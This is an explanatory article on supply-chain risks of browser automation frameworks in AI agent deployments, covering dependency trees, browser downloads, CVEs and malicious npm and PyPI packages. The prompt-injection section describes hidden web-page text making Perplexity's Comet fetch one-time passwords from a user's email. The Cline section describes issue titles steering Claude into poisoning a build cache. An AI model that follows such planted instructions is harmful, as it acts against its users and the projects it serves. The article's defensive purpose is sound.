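# Supply-chain security of browser automation frameworks (Puppeteer, Playwright, Selenium) in AI agent deployments

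## What does an AI agent install along with a browser automation framework?

A browser automation framework is a library that lets a program control a web browser by opening pages, clicking, typing and reading the results. Developers have long used such libraries to test websites. The best-known are Selenium, an open-source project started in 2004; Puppeteer, from Google's Chrome team; and Playwright, from Microsoft. More recently, many developers have also used these frameworks to build browser agents, in which a language model operates a browser to carry out tasks.

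A browser contains many millions of lines of code. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies building agents therefore modify an existing browser or run extra software beside it. These companies often have little browser expertise. Most of the software they deploy was written by others, and their supply chain consists of that software, including packages, the browser, operating-system libraries and servers. Supply-chain security deals with the flaws and malicious code that can arrive through those parts.

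### One request, there and back

Ukani and colleagues describe a browser agent as a loop. Software describes the current page to the model, receives an action, executes it in the browser, and then stops or starts again.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as browser control, to an AI model through the Model Context Protocol. Playwright introduces its MCP server with an example in which a user asks an agent to add "Buy groceries" to a to-do list on a demonstration site. The agent program, which manages the conversation with the model, sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured call to a tool named `browser_navigate`, with the site's address. The agent program passes the call to the MCP server, which calls the Playwright library, which sends commands to the browser over a control protocol. The browser then fetches the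 page and runs its scripts, as it would for any visitor.

Playwright then reads the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The MCP server returns it as a few lines of text, including one for a text box with the reference `e5`. In its second call, the model asks to type "Buy groceries" into `e5`. The next snapshot contains the new list item and the words "1 item left", and the task is complete.

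Snapshots of this kind use much less text than HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Aram Vardanyan, who ran a browser agent in production for a year, gives the example of a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. Vardanyan also describes where the tree falls short, for instance on pages with unlabeled buttons. The drawback of snapshots is that the model acts on whatever the framework reports. In July 2026, Microsoft fixed a bug that had dropped the names of some buttons from Playwright's snapshots. According to *What's new in Playwright 1.62*, a review by the testing vendor Bug0, an agent in that position gets a page with no button and reasons confidently from there.

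Browser automation frameworks control browsers mostly through two protocols. The DevTools Protocol, which Chrome's own developer tools use, lets a library send commands directly to the browser. With the classic version of WebDriver, a web standard, the library sends commands to a separate driver program, such as ChromeDriver, which passes them to the browser. A Selenium deployment with Chrome therefore has one more executable to keep up to date. Google built Puppeteer on the DevTools Protocol, and its *Tools from Chrome for frictionless, automated testing* describes the Chrome team's plan to move Puppeteer to WebDriver BiDi, a newer protocol that the major browser vendors designed together.

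### The layers of a deployment

The example above includes most of the layers in a typical deployment. Each layer has its own publisher and its own way of determining which version runs. For packages, this is usually a lockfile, which records the exact version and checksum of each one installed.

| Layer | Example | Usual origin | What settles the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent library | Browser Use | Package registry (PyPI, npm) | Lockfile |
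| Framework package | Playwright, Puppeteer, Selenium | Package registry | Lockfile |
| Transitive packages | `puppeteer-core`, which Puppeteer pulls in | Package registry | Lockfile |
| Bundled browser, driver | Chrome for Testing, ChromeDriver | Download servers of Google or Microsoft | Usually the framework's version |
| Operating-system libraries | Graphics and font libraries on Linux | The Linux distribution | Date of installation |
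| Container image | Playwright's official image | Microsoft's container registry | Image tag |
| Control server | MCP server, Selenium Grid | Package registry or separate download | Start command or configuration |

A project names its direct dependencies itself, while other packages pull in its transitive dependencies. The bundled browser is the matching build that a framework release downloads, rather than a browser already on the machine. A container image packs operating-system files and programs into one unit that a team can run on different machines. Microsoft's Playwright image includes Ubuntu and Node.js, so its users also inherit the flaws in both. Microsoft no longer publishes floating tags such as `latest` for the image, and Playwright advises users to pin a specific version. Selenium Grid is a server that accepts WebDriver commands over a network and distributes them among browsers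 on other machines.

Teams do not always see these layers. In a forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, reported that its browser agent would not start because it tried at run time to download an outdated Playwright driver, version 1.57.0, that was no longer on Microsoft's servers. Another user's post, *Antigravity browser agent not working on Apple Silicon (Mac OS X)*, lists a complete Node.js executable and a copy of the Playwright libraries in that driver folder. These are two users' accounts of one product, but they show how an application can include a second language runtime and an old framework release that the person running it never chose.

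An agent library can also use different browsers on different machines. Ukani and colleagues read the source code of Browser Use, an open-source agent library, and found that it first tried to open the Chrome already installed on the machine, with a separate profile. If it found none, it used a Chromium that Playwright had installed. The same code might therefore run in a self-updating Chrome on a developer's laptop and, on a server, in a Chromium build that stays the same until someone replaces it.

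### How each framework obtains its browser

Most of these downloads are now Chrome for Testing, Google's set of Chrome builds for automation, which do not update themselves. Google's *Chrome for Testing* explains that ordinary Chrome can update between runs, making it hard to get the same result from the same test twice, and that developers can't return to an old version of it to reproduce a bug. Google publishes a testing build and a matching ChromeDriver for every Chrome release.

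**Puppeteer** downloads its browser through an install script, code that runs automatically when the package is installed. According to Puppeteer's *Installation*, the script fetches a compatible version of Chrome for Testing, about 282 MB on Linux, and a smaller program for running without a window. Both go into a cache folder in the user's home directory. Many package managers now block install scripts by default because attackers have abused them. When the script is blocked, Puppeteer fails with an error at launch until someone installs the browser manually or adds Puppeteer to the list of permitted scripts. Google also publishes `puppeteer-core`, the same library without a browser, for teams that manage browsers themselves.

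Since version 1.38, installing the **Playwright** package has not downloaded any browsers. Developers run `playwright install` afterwards to download them, by default from Microsoft's content delivery network, according to Playwright's *Browsers* page. Each Playwright release needs specific browser builds, so developers generally have to run the command again after updating the package. With a further option, the command also installs the Linux libraries that the browsers need, and requests administrator rights to do so.

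Playwright originally used builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Playwright's *Release notes* announce the switch to Chrome for Testing in version 1.57, with an exception for Linux on Arm processors that lasted until 1.63. The default installation also includes Firefox and WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. Playwright relies on its own patches to both and does not work with the branded versions, so a security fix from Mozilla or Apple reaches these copies only through a new Playwright build. Playwright deletes a browser version only once no installation on the machine requires it, so one forgotten project is enough to keep an old browser on disk.

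Playwright's *Configuration* lists Google Chrome, in a visible window, as the default for Playwright's MCP server. According to Playwright's *Getting Started*, the browser downloads automatically on first use, which on a new machine can be when the agent begins its first task. The suggested setup starts the server with a command ending in `@latest`, which fetches the newest release from the npm registry regardless of the project's lockfile. Since version 1.62, released in July 2026, the Playwright package has included the MCP server, according to Microsoft's notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A project that starts this bundled copy instead gets the server version that matches its framework and browser builds, and its lockfile covers the server along with the rest of the package.

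**Selenium** has packages for several programming languages, each of which includes a helper program called Selenium Manager. When a script starts a browser, Selenium Manager looks for a suitable driver on the machine and downloads one if it finds none. It can also download a browser, such as Chrome for Testing. Because these downloads happen at run time, a machine that passed inspection after installation may have new executables after its first task. A team that runs Selenium Grid also has to update the Grid server, and each machine behind it has its own browsers and drivers.

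According to Puppeteer's *Configuration*, it downloads browsers through Node.js's HTTPS client, which verifies TLS certificates unless the user sets an environment variable that turns verification off. A valid certificate shows that the file came from the right server, while a recorded hash shows that it is the expected file. Neither Puppeteer's nor Playwright's installation documentation describes a hash or signature check on the browser archive. The code might do more than the documentation describes, but it is safer to assume that the download relies on trusting the server and the connection.

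A company that points Playwright at an internal mirror has to trust that mirror instead. The sample addresses in Playwright's instructions for this use plain `http`, so a team that copied them would also lose the certificate check. The maintainers of Nix, a package manager designed for reproducible installations, have added the missing hash check for their users. An update script in a commit by Coudron fetches Playwright's browser archives and writes their SHA-256 hashes into the package definition, so a later download with different contents fails.

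### Why an agent is not a test

Leaving automatic updates out of Chrome for Testing was reasonable, because a test browser mostly visits the developer's own site, with invented accounts, for a few minutes. Ordinary users open pages from all over the web, and Google describes automatic updates as good for them because the updates keep their browser current and secure. A browser agent is as exposed as an ordinary user but often runs a test browser without those updates.

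The most important difference is that nobody fixes the list of pages in advance. Ukani and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to find the best sushi restaurant nearby and reserve a table on a free evening. The agent visits sites that the user never named, reads the user's location and calendar, and changes a record on somebody's server. Pages can also shape what the agent can do. Since version 1.64, Playwright's MCP server has supported WebMCP, an experimental browser interface that lets a page register its own tools, and it offers those tools to the model unless the operator opts out.

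Agents also tend to be logged in to websites. Playwright's MCP server preserves cookies and login state between sessions by default. Its command-line counterpart, `playwright-cli`, now starts every session with an empty profile unless the user asks otherwise, according to *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.64*. Ukani and colleagues found that some agents use the operator's main browser profile, so a flaw in the agent can expose years of browsing history and stored credentials.

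An agent needs a key for its model provider and often others, such as for email or a database. Operators commonly pass these keys in environment variables, which every package loaded into the same process can read and which child processes inherit unless the developer prevents it. Test machines hold secrets too, but an agent in production holds live ones. A production agent may also run for days, and its browser keeps using the version it started with until it is restarted, even if a newer one has been installed.

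Finally, Playwright's MCP server always enables a tool that runs JavaScript in the page and another, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, that runs a snippet of Playwright code. Developers write such code for test suites, where a colleague can review it, but an agent's model writes it during the task, after reading web pages written by strangers.

Prompt injection is the best-known attack on agents. Someone places text where a model will read it, such as in a web page or an email, so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from the material they are processing, and it requires no flaw in the browser or the framework.

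Vardanyan describes a demonstration in which the security team at Brave, a browser maker, attacked Perplexity's Comet browser by hiding instructions in a web page, as white text on a white background or in HTML comments. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet went to other sites and carried out sensitive actions there, such as fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. This attack could work even with every component up to date, whereas a software vulnerability is an error in code that a corrected version removes. Vardanyan argues that filters against prompt injection make the attack succeed less often but don't eliminate it, so the limits on an agent belong in ordinary program code. Conversely, an agent whose model ignored every planted instruction would still be in danger from a page that exploits an unpatched browser, because loading the page can be enough.

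### Vulnerable, outdated and malicious

People often speak of "bad dependencies" as though they were one problem. There are three, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

A vulnerable component contains an unintentional flaw that an attacker can exploit. The remedy is to install the fix once its authors publish one. Until then, a team can disable the affected feature, isolate the component or accept the risk. Public databases track these flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, each made up of a year and a serial number, so that vendor announcements and scanner reports can refer to the same flaw. Two scores often accompany the number. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, and EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. A flaw can score high on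 CVSS and low on EPSS, since attackers may ignore a severe flaw. Neither score reflects whether a particular agent ever runs the affected code.

An outdated component is one that is behind the current release. It may have no known flaw, and the newest release may have one that nobody has reported. Age matters because newer versions accumulate fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where to look in older versions. Browsers become outdated especially fast, and one that does not update itself falls behind without any visible sign. The remedy is to update regularly, whether or not a scanner has reported a problem.

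A malicious component contains code written to do harm. An attacker may publish it under a name resembling that of a popular package, or take over a maintainer's account and add the code to a trusted package. The team has to remove the package rather than wait for a fixed version, treat every secret it could access as stolen, and often rebuild the machine. Quick updates, which fix vulnerable components, can also install malicious ones.

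A lockfile helps with part of this. A new Playwright project in Node.js includes one, usually `package-lock.json`. In strict mode, a package manager installs the versions recorded in the lockfile and rejects any package whose contents do not match the recorded checksum, so a newly published malicious release does not enter the next build. If someone creates or updates the lockfile with a malicious version, however, later builds install that version too. The recorded versions also become outdated unless someone updates them. The lockfile covers only the project's packages, not the browser archive, the Linux libraries or a server started with `@latest`.

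## How do third-party dependencies widen the attack surface?

A lockfile usually lists many more packages than the team chose. Every package has a manifest, a short file naming the other packages it needs. The package manager follows these names until it reaches packages with no dependencies, and all the packages it collects form the dependency tree.

### How a tree grows

Puppeteer's browser downloader, a separate package named `@puppeteer/browsers`, shows how quickly a dependency tree can grow. According to release comparisons published by Socket, a company that analyzes open-source packages, version 1.4.0 replaced three small packages for working through a proxy server with one, `proxy-agent`. The manifest became two lines shorter, but the tree grew because `proxy-agent` supports many kinds of proxy and needs further packages for each. A recent version of `proxy-agent` brings in 26 other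 packages.

Some dependencies do work that few users would expect. Companies can distribute proxy settings as a PAC file, a small JavaScript program that picks a proxy for each web address. A library that supports PAC files has to run that program, so it needs a JavaScript engine or a sandbox. In a GitHub issue, a developer reported that a Puppeteer script crashed after being combined with its packages into one file, because it could not find a file belonging to `vm2`, a sandbox for untrusted JavaScript. The developer had never asked for a sandbox and discovered this one only because of the crash, tracing the error from `puppeteer-core` through `proxy-agent`, `pac-proxy-agent`, `pac-resolver` and `degenerator` to `vm2`. The maintainer of `vm2` abandoned the project in 2023, after researchers had repeatedly found ways to escape the sandbox. Puppeteer's dependency tree later contained a build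 of QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, instead of `vm2`.

Each third-party package adds code that runs with the agent's permissions, so even the package that draws Puppeteer's download progress bar could in principle read the agent's API keys. Each package also has at least one account that can publish new versions, and an attacker who takes over that account can reach every project that installs the package, directly or through another dependency.

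The packages also change on schedules that the team does not set. An older `puppeteer-core` manifest in Chromium's source repository pins four dependencies to exact versions, so they change only when Puppeteer publishes a release, but it gives ranges for three others. The range for the WebSocket library `ws`, `^8.18.3`, allows that version and any later one below 9. Unless a lockfile pins the version, a fix or a bad release within the range arrives at the next installation without any action by the Puppeteer team.

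### What the counts measure

Registry pages usually list only direct dependencies, which can be a small part of the tree. licenses.dev's *puppeteer-core v24.43.1* covers the full tree of a version from spring 2026. The tree has 79 packages, of which only seven are direct dependencies. At least three contain only type definitions, which help programmers check their code and do not run. Seventy of the 79 are there only to support the browser downloader, so a program that connects to an already running browser has little use for them.

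In May 2026 the Puppeteer team cut the downloader's dependencies and code size. DepScope's *@puppeteer/browsers*, a page of registry data, lists seven dependencies and 1,174 KB of minified code for version 2.13.1, from early that month, and two direct dependencies and 46 KB for version 3.0.4. Most of that was a real reduction, but some of the work moved elsewhere. Users behind a proxy now have to install `proxy-agent` themselves, which brings its packages back. According to Puppeteer's *System requirements*, the operating system's own `unzip`, `tar.exe` or PowerShell unpacks Chrome, and no lockfile records the versions of these programs. On July 1, version 3.0.6 went back to using a package for zip files, `yauzl`, according to *Key Changes in Puppeteer browsers-v3.0.6*, so the count of two lasted only a few weeks.

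Puppeteer 25.11.0, from September 2026, has six direct dependencies, according to DepScope's *puppeteer*. One of them, `puppeteer-core`, also has six, most of them the same, according to DepScope's *puppeteer-core*. If the dependencies of those packages haven't changed since the spring, the full tree now holds roughly thirty packages.

Playwright's dependency tree is much shorter. DepScope lists `playwright-core` as the only dependency of `playwright`, and DepScope's *playwright-core* lists none. The full tree in licenses.dev's *playwright v1.54.0*, from 2025, has one more package, `fsevents`, which watches files on macOS. Playwright's MCP server adds no packages if a project runs the copy included in Playwright.

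Selenium has no single dependency count because its Python, Java and JavaScript packages each have their own dependency tree. A count would also miss Selenium Manager, a compiled Rust program. The manifests of the Python and JavaScript packages that include it don't list its Rust libraries.

The software around a browser automation framework can add far more to the attack surface than the framework does. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) examines the source code of Browser Use and counts the web driver, the execution environment and external dependencies as part of such an agent's attack surface, along with the model. For example, DepScope lists 26 direct dependencies for `browser-devtools-mcp`, a third-party MCP server built on Playwright, including client libraries for Amazon's cloud, an image-processing package and an analytics client.

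The largest dependency counts are for whole container images. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : puppeteer* lists 1,795 dependencies for an image of `browserless/chrome`, a ready-made browser server. The image contains Puppeteer 19.6.2 and was last released almost two years before the listing.

| Software | Count | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `puppeteer-core` 24.43.1 | 79 | Full tree, type definitions included | licenses.dev |
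| `puppeteer` 25.11.0 | 6 | Direct dependencies | DepScope |
| `playwright` 1.54.0 | 2 | Full tree | licenses.dev |
| `playwright-core` 1.59.1 | 0 | Direct dependencies | DepScope |
| `browser-devtools-mcp` | 26 | Direct dependencies | DepScope |
| `browserless/chrome` image | 1,795 | Dependencies in the whole image | ecosyste.ms |

### Two flaws in the plumbing

Puppeteer's downloader used the package `tar-fs` to unpack tar archives until May 2026. In March 2025, a flaw in the package became public as CVE-2024-12905. When `tar-fs` unpacked a specially made archive, it could write files outside the intended folder and overwrite, for example, a script that the machine would later run. The flaw affected all three release series, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.16.4 and 2.1.2, and in the newest series by 3.0.8.

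Web pages that the agent visits have no contact with this code. A different package opened Chrome's zip archive, so `tar-fs` mattered mainly for Firefox on Linux. To exploit the flaw through Puppeteer, an attacker would have had to replace the browser archive on the download server, on a company's mirror or in transit. Anyone able to do that could also supply a malicious browser, which Puppeteer would start. The flaw adds risk mostly where the download runs with more privileges than the browser has later, such as when a team installs the browser as administrator while building a container image.

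How the fix reached users depended on how each manifest specified the `tar-fs` version. Version 1.4.0 of the downloader required exactly 2.1.1, the last release in its series before the fix. Projects using that downloader could not get the fix by refreshing their lockfiles and had to update Puppeteer or manually override `tar-fs` with a newer version. Later versions of the downloader accepted a range starting at 3.0.8, which already excluded the flaw, and according to Socket, Puppeteer raised that minimum to 3.1.0 in version 2.10.6. A later manifest, also by the Chromium developers, starts at 3.1.1. The higher minimums mattered because researchers found two more flaws of the same kind in 2025, CVE-2025-48387 and CVE-2025-59343, which the `tar-fs` maintainers fixed in 3.0.9 and 3.1.1.

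Cypress, a browser-testing tool, took more than four months to move to fixed versions of `tar-fs`. Cypress' *14.5.4* (2025), dated August 6, announces the update to versions 2.1.3 and 3.1.0 and says it will stop users' dependency audits from flagging Cypress. Cypress contained two copies of the package, and each needed its own fix. Both new copies were vulnerable to CVE-2025-59343, which became public the following month.

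The other library, `ws`, is still a direct dependency of `puppeteer-core`. It handles WebSocket connections, which stay open so both sides can send messages. The DevTools Protocol can run over these connections. In June 2024, the maintainers of `ws` fixed CVE-2024-37890, a flaw that let anyone crash a server built on the library by sending a request with too many headers. In the current release series, the flaw affected versions 8.0.0 to 8.17.0.

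In Puppeteer, `ws` acts as the client and the browser is the server, so an outsider has no way to send it such a request. But the third-party MCP server with 26 dependencies also lists `ws`, and if that server accepts WebSocket connections, an old version of the library could let a stranger stop the agent's work. A team therefore has to check how each program uses the package, because the same version can be harmless in one and a problem in another. Snyk, a security company, lists no vulnerabilities for Puppeteer's latest version, but notes that this figure excludes flaws in its dependencies.

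### Parts that no manifest shows

Some code reaches an agent's browser without passing through a package manager. Ukani and colleagues tested how browser agents respond to cookie-consent banners on a shoe shop website, where one page showed the banner beside the content, another showed it over the content, and a third showed no content until the visitor answered. Browser Use accepted all cookies only on the third page when it ran with Chrome, but on all three when it ran with Chromium. The difference arose because Browser Use loaded an extension by default in Chromium, "I still don't care about cookies", which removes banners by accepting the cookies.

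Extra tracking cookies are a small harm. The extension's access is more worrying, because removing banners on any site requires permission to read and change pages on every site, including those where the agent is logged in. Using the extension therefore means trusting its publisher much as one trusts a package's publisher, yet a list of Browser Use's Python packages would not include it. The test dates from 2025, and the default extensions can change with any release. Operators can check which ones they have by listing the extensions in a running agent's browser.

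A library can also change how a browser behaves without adding any code to it. Browsers often store a third party's data, such as an advertiser's, separately for each site that embeds it, so that the third party can't follow a user across sites. Ukani and colleagues found that when Browser Use ran the Chrome already installed on the machine, Chrome separated less data than it normally does. The difference probably came from the settings Browser Use started it with, since the browser itself was an ordinary one.

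Add-ons have dependencies of their own. Stealth plugins try to hide the signs of automation from websites that block automated browsers. In a July 2022 exchange that Lightrun reposted from GitHub, a developer using `playwright-core` with the stealth plugin `puppeteer-extra-plugin-stealth` found that the project was also downloading Puppeteer. The plugin needed a package that expected a second package, which in turn expected Puppeteer. The package manager installed all of them automatically, and Puppeteer's install script downloaded its own Chromium. The plugin's maintainer promised to drop these requirements or make them optional, and meanwhile suggested a setting that skips the browser download. The example is old, but any add-on can lengthen Playwright's short dependency tree in the same way. Stealth plugins also give teams a reason to postpone browser updates, since a new browser version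 can stop the plugin from hiding the automation.

Cloudflare, which runs hosted browsers for its customers, maintains a fork of Puppeteer for them, a copy that it develops separately. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes version 1.0.4 of the fork, from the summer of 2025, as in sync with Puppeteer 22.13.1. Puppeteer's *Changelog* dates that version to July 17, 2024, so the fork was about a year behind, which can't be seen from its version number. Puppeteer had reached 24.8.1 by May 2025. Cloudflare chooses the browser version on its own servers, so the delay did not make the browser old, but any fix to the library since July 2024 had to wait until Cloudflare copied it.

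DepScope's *@cloudflare/puppeteer* lists four direct dependencies for a later version of the fork, fewer than for Puppeteer itself, but 41 maintainers, compared with two for Puppeteer. If all 41 accounts can publish, each is a possible target for password theft, a risk that the dependency count doesn't measure.

### Is a short tree safer?

A small dependency tree does protect against one important kind of attack, the hijacking of a dependency. If someone had hijacked a small proxy package in Puppeteer's tree in the spring of 2026, new Puppeteer installations could have downloaded the malicious release from npm, but a project that depended only on Playwright would not have. In 2025, npm listed four accounts with publishing rights to *playwright-core*, one of them a bot, whereas Puppeteer's 79 packages had many unrelated publishers. Playwright's developers could still have bundled the malicious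 release into their own package, but they would have had to adopt it first, and that delay gives others time to notice.

The protection against ordinary flaws is weaker. The same npm page lists `playwright-core` at 8 MB and 337 files. Much of the code Playwright uses to unpack archives, work through proxies and talk to browsers comes from outside authors, and Microsoft bundles copies of it into Playwright's releases. Debian's copy of the source code for an older version includes a `bundles` folder and a 230 KB file of third-party notices.

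Packing changes who has to act when one of those libraries has a flaw. When Puppeteer listed `tar-fs` with a version range, a team could install the fixed version on the day it came out. With a packed copy, the team has to wait for a new Playwright release and may not know it needs one. But most teams don't follow 79 packages closely, and many will be better off if one organization with full-time staff does it for them. Puppeteer's change in May 2026 had a clearer benefit because it removed most of the downloader's code as well as most of its dependencies, which left less code to patch.

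Neither approach shrinks the browser, which is the largest part of the installation. The Chrome for Testing build that Puppeteer downloads on Linux is about 35 times the size of `playwright-core`. A team that moves to Playwright for its shorter dependency tree still has to keep a browser up to date, and the default installation adds Firefox and WebKit unless the team requests only one browser.

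## How does malicious code get into the packages an agent installs?

Anyone can open an account on npm or PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, and publish code within minutes. Publishing a decoy package and waiting for someone to install it takes little effort, and attackers have targeted Puppeteer and Playwright users this way since at least 2024. Taking over a package that people already trust is harder, but everyone who updates it then receives the attacker's version. In 2026 attackers took over several packages that AI agents and coding assistants use.

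### Names that look right

Attackers can publish malicious code under a name that is a slight misspelling of a popular package's name, an old trick called typosquatting. In late 2024, a campaign on npm imitated Puppeteer in this way. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious open-source packages, has an entry from those weeks for a lookalike named `puppeteerwweb`, *MAL-2024-10436* (2024). Attackers were still using the method in 2026, when OSV's *MAL-2026-11361* (2026) listed `puppetewebr` on July 30.

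The same month, a decoy of Playwright's Python package appeared on PyPI as `playwrightr`, one letter longer than the real name. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10020* (2026), installing it on Windows downloaded a program, removed the mark that makes Windows warn about files from the internet, and ran the program hidden. That program downloaded others, which mined cryptocurrency.

On August 5, 2026, OSV listed three npm packages named `playwrite` within fourteen hours. Each name begins with a scope, a prefix such as `@zzzcrypto/` that belongs to one publisher, so a simple typing error would not lead anyone to it. A victim would more likely have copied the name from a link, a README or an AI tool's suggestion. The package in OSV's *MAL-2026-12057* (2026) had a `launch()` function, as Playwright's browsers do, but it returned an object whose methods did nothing. A developer would have noticed this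 quickly, but only after the install script had gathered credentials and sent them off. The other two, in OSV's *MAL-2026-13213* (2026) and OSV's *MAL-2026-12099* (2026), did not need an install script. When a program imported them, they sent all of its environment variables to a Telegram chat.

The fake npm package `playwright-test-plugin` has a name that sounds like a real Playwright add-on, with no misspelling to give it away. GitLab's *Malicious code in playwright-test-plugin (npm)* attributes it to a campaign called PhantomRaven and describes a payload that steals tokens and credentials. GitLab's *MAL-2025-42057* (2025) dates the advisory to August 2025 and links to a report by the security company Koi on malware that PhantomRaven hid in invisible dependencies. A dependency can be invisible because npm lets a package specify it by web address, and code at that address never passes through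 the registry.

When a developer asks an AI coding tool for a program, the code it writes sometimes imports a plausible package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But an attacker can give the same models similar requests, note which invented names recur, and register them, so the next installation succeeds and brings in the attacker's package. This attack is called slopsquatting.

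OpenSourceMalware describes an npm campaign of August 2026 as slopsquatting. The example it gives, `checkout-mobile-bnpl`, is presented as a kit for adding buy-now-pay-later payments to a mobile app. Its class has methods for starting up, reporting a version and setting options, but none does anything useful with payments. The last line of the file quietly loads a helper that runs as soon as a program imports the package.

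Slopsquatting matters more when the tool that invents the name also installs the package. Bloom Security studied AI agents at dozens of organizations and found that they installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting transitive packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom sells protection against this risk, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but even a fraction of 350 is more than most people would check by hand.

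Attackers can also target a company's private packages by publishing malicious public packages with the same names and higher version numbers. A package manager that checks both the private and public registries may install the highest version it finds. Microsoft analyzed a group of malicious npm packages that used the version number 100.100.100. A team that has wrapped Playwright in an internal package is exposed to this attack unless it ties the package name to its private registry.

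### Taking over a trusted package

A build system traditionally needs a publishing token to publish packages automatically. The token is a password-like string that the registry accepts in place of a person logging in, so anyone who copies it can publish as the project.

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant distributed through npm. On February 17, 2026, someone used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, as The Hacker News (2026) reported from the maintainers' advisory. The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent that people run on their own machines. The version was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity put the downloads at roughly 4,000. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malware and the script did not start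 its background service, but the attacker could have used the same token to install anything else.

An unauthorized release of Cline reached thousands of people through an attack that, The Hacker News reports, followed a route to Cline's tokens that security researcher Adnan Khan had already worked out. Cline had set up Claude to reply to new GitHub issues and let it run commands in the project's build system. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore attempt a prompt injection by opening an issue with instructions to Claude in its title. The resulting commands could fill the cache shared by Cline's build jobs with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly release job, which held the publishing secrets, would load the altered entries and run the attacker's code.

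A month later, on March 19, 2026, a group called TeamPCP added a credential stealer to the GitHub Action for Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner (Desimone, 2026, *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*). Many projects run Trivy through this action, which is a ready-made step for automated builds. Builds that used the poisoned action exposed their secrets, including LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI.

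LiteLLM is a Python library for calling models from many providers, so agent developers often use it, and it handles their API keys. On March 24, TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that anyone who installed or upgraded without a pinned version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day was exposed. It also warns about Docker images built in that window, which would have kept the malicious code after PyPI removed it.

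The package in the title of Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* (2026) is LiteLLM. If those downloads were spread evenly over the day, about 800,000 would fall in that window. Probably far fewer were malicious copies, since projects with pinned versions kept getting older releases.

Trend Micro describes three stages in which the malware collected credentials, spread through Kubernetes (the system many companies use to run containers), and left a back door for running further code. On March 27, TeamPCP also poisoned `telnyx`, another PyPI package, and hid part of the malicious code inside audio files.

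Plushcap's *Socket Blog*, an index of Socket's posts, lists an October 21, 2026 post about a compromise of LiteLLM's PyPI package and Docker images to steal cloud and AI credentials. The title of an October 10 post refers to secret-stealing workflows that ran 11 days before the LiteLLM attack. If this is the March attack, the workflows ran before anyone poisoned Trivy's action, so Trivy may not have been the only source of leaked secrets.

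Desimone attributes the Axios compromise, which people often mention together with these, to a different attacker, presumably one working for the North Korean state. Axios is a JavaScript library for web requests and one of the most widely used packages on npm. On the night of March 30, an attacker who controlled a maintainer's npm account changed the account's email address and published malicious versions in both release series (1.14.1 and 0.30.4). The attacker left Axios's own code unchanged and added a dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose install script put malware on the machine.

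Desimone, who works at the security company Elastic, detected the malicious Axios versions with a tool he had built three days earlier. The tool used a language model to compare new releases of popular packages with the previous ones. His email to npm's security address bounced, and npm's reporting form returned an error. Elastic's monitoring already showed affected organizations. The Axios team removed the versions fairly quickly, and the attacker's server was struggling to handle the number of infected machines contacting it.

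The attackers had put effort into deceiving package maintainers. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js developer, describes an approach from someone who was a little too professional, pressed for immediate action, and asked the developer to install "review software" from a direct download link. It also names the developers of Lodash, dotenv and other very popular packages as targets of the same campaign. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by August, Amazon was linking the surge in poisoned open-source packages to a North Korean group.

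In July an attacker published a malicious version of `jscrambler`, a JavaScript build tool. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) reports that Socket flagged the release six minutes after it appeared. Nobody has established whether the attacker had compromised the npm account or the build pipeline. The project's GitHub repository had no commit or tag for the version, and LiteLLM's malicious versions had no matching GitHub release. Before installing a package, a team can check whether its version has a matching commit, tag or release on GitHub.

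| Release | Date in 2026 | Attacker's way in | Exposure | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline CLI 2.3.0 | February 17 | npm token | About 8 hours | About 4,000 of this version |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24 | PyPI credentials, stolen through Trivy's action | 5 hours 21 minutes | 3.6 million a day, all versions |
| Axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 | March 30 | Maintainer's npm account | Brief, by Desimone's account | Among the highest on npm |
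| jscrambler 8.14.0 | July 11 | npm account or build pipeline | Flagged after 6 minutes | 15,800 a week, all versions |

An attacker can also publish a useful package and add malicious code later. `codexui-android` received malicious code about a month after its launch in 2026. By then, such a package has users and a record of harmless releases, so a rule against brand-new packages would not block it. A waiting period before installing any new version would at least delay the malicious release.

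### Have attackers hijacked the frameworks themselves?

No official release of Puppeteer, Playwright or Selenium is known to have carried malicious code. On May 13, 2026, GitHub flagged version 3.0.1 of `@puppeteer/browsers`, Puppeteer's official browser downloader, as malware and told users to consider any computer with it fully compromised. But GitHub withdrew the warning as a false positive less than seven hours later, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3654* (2026).

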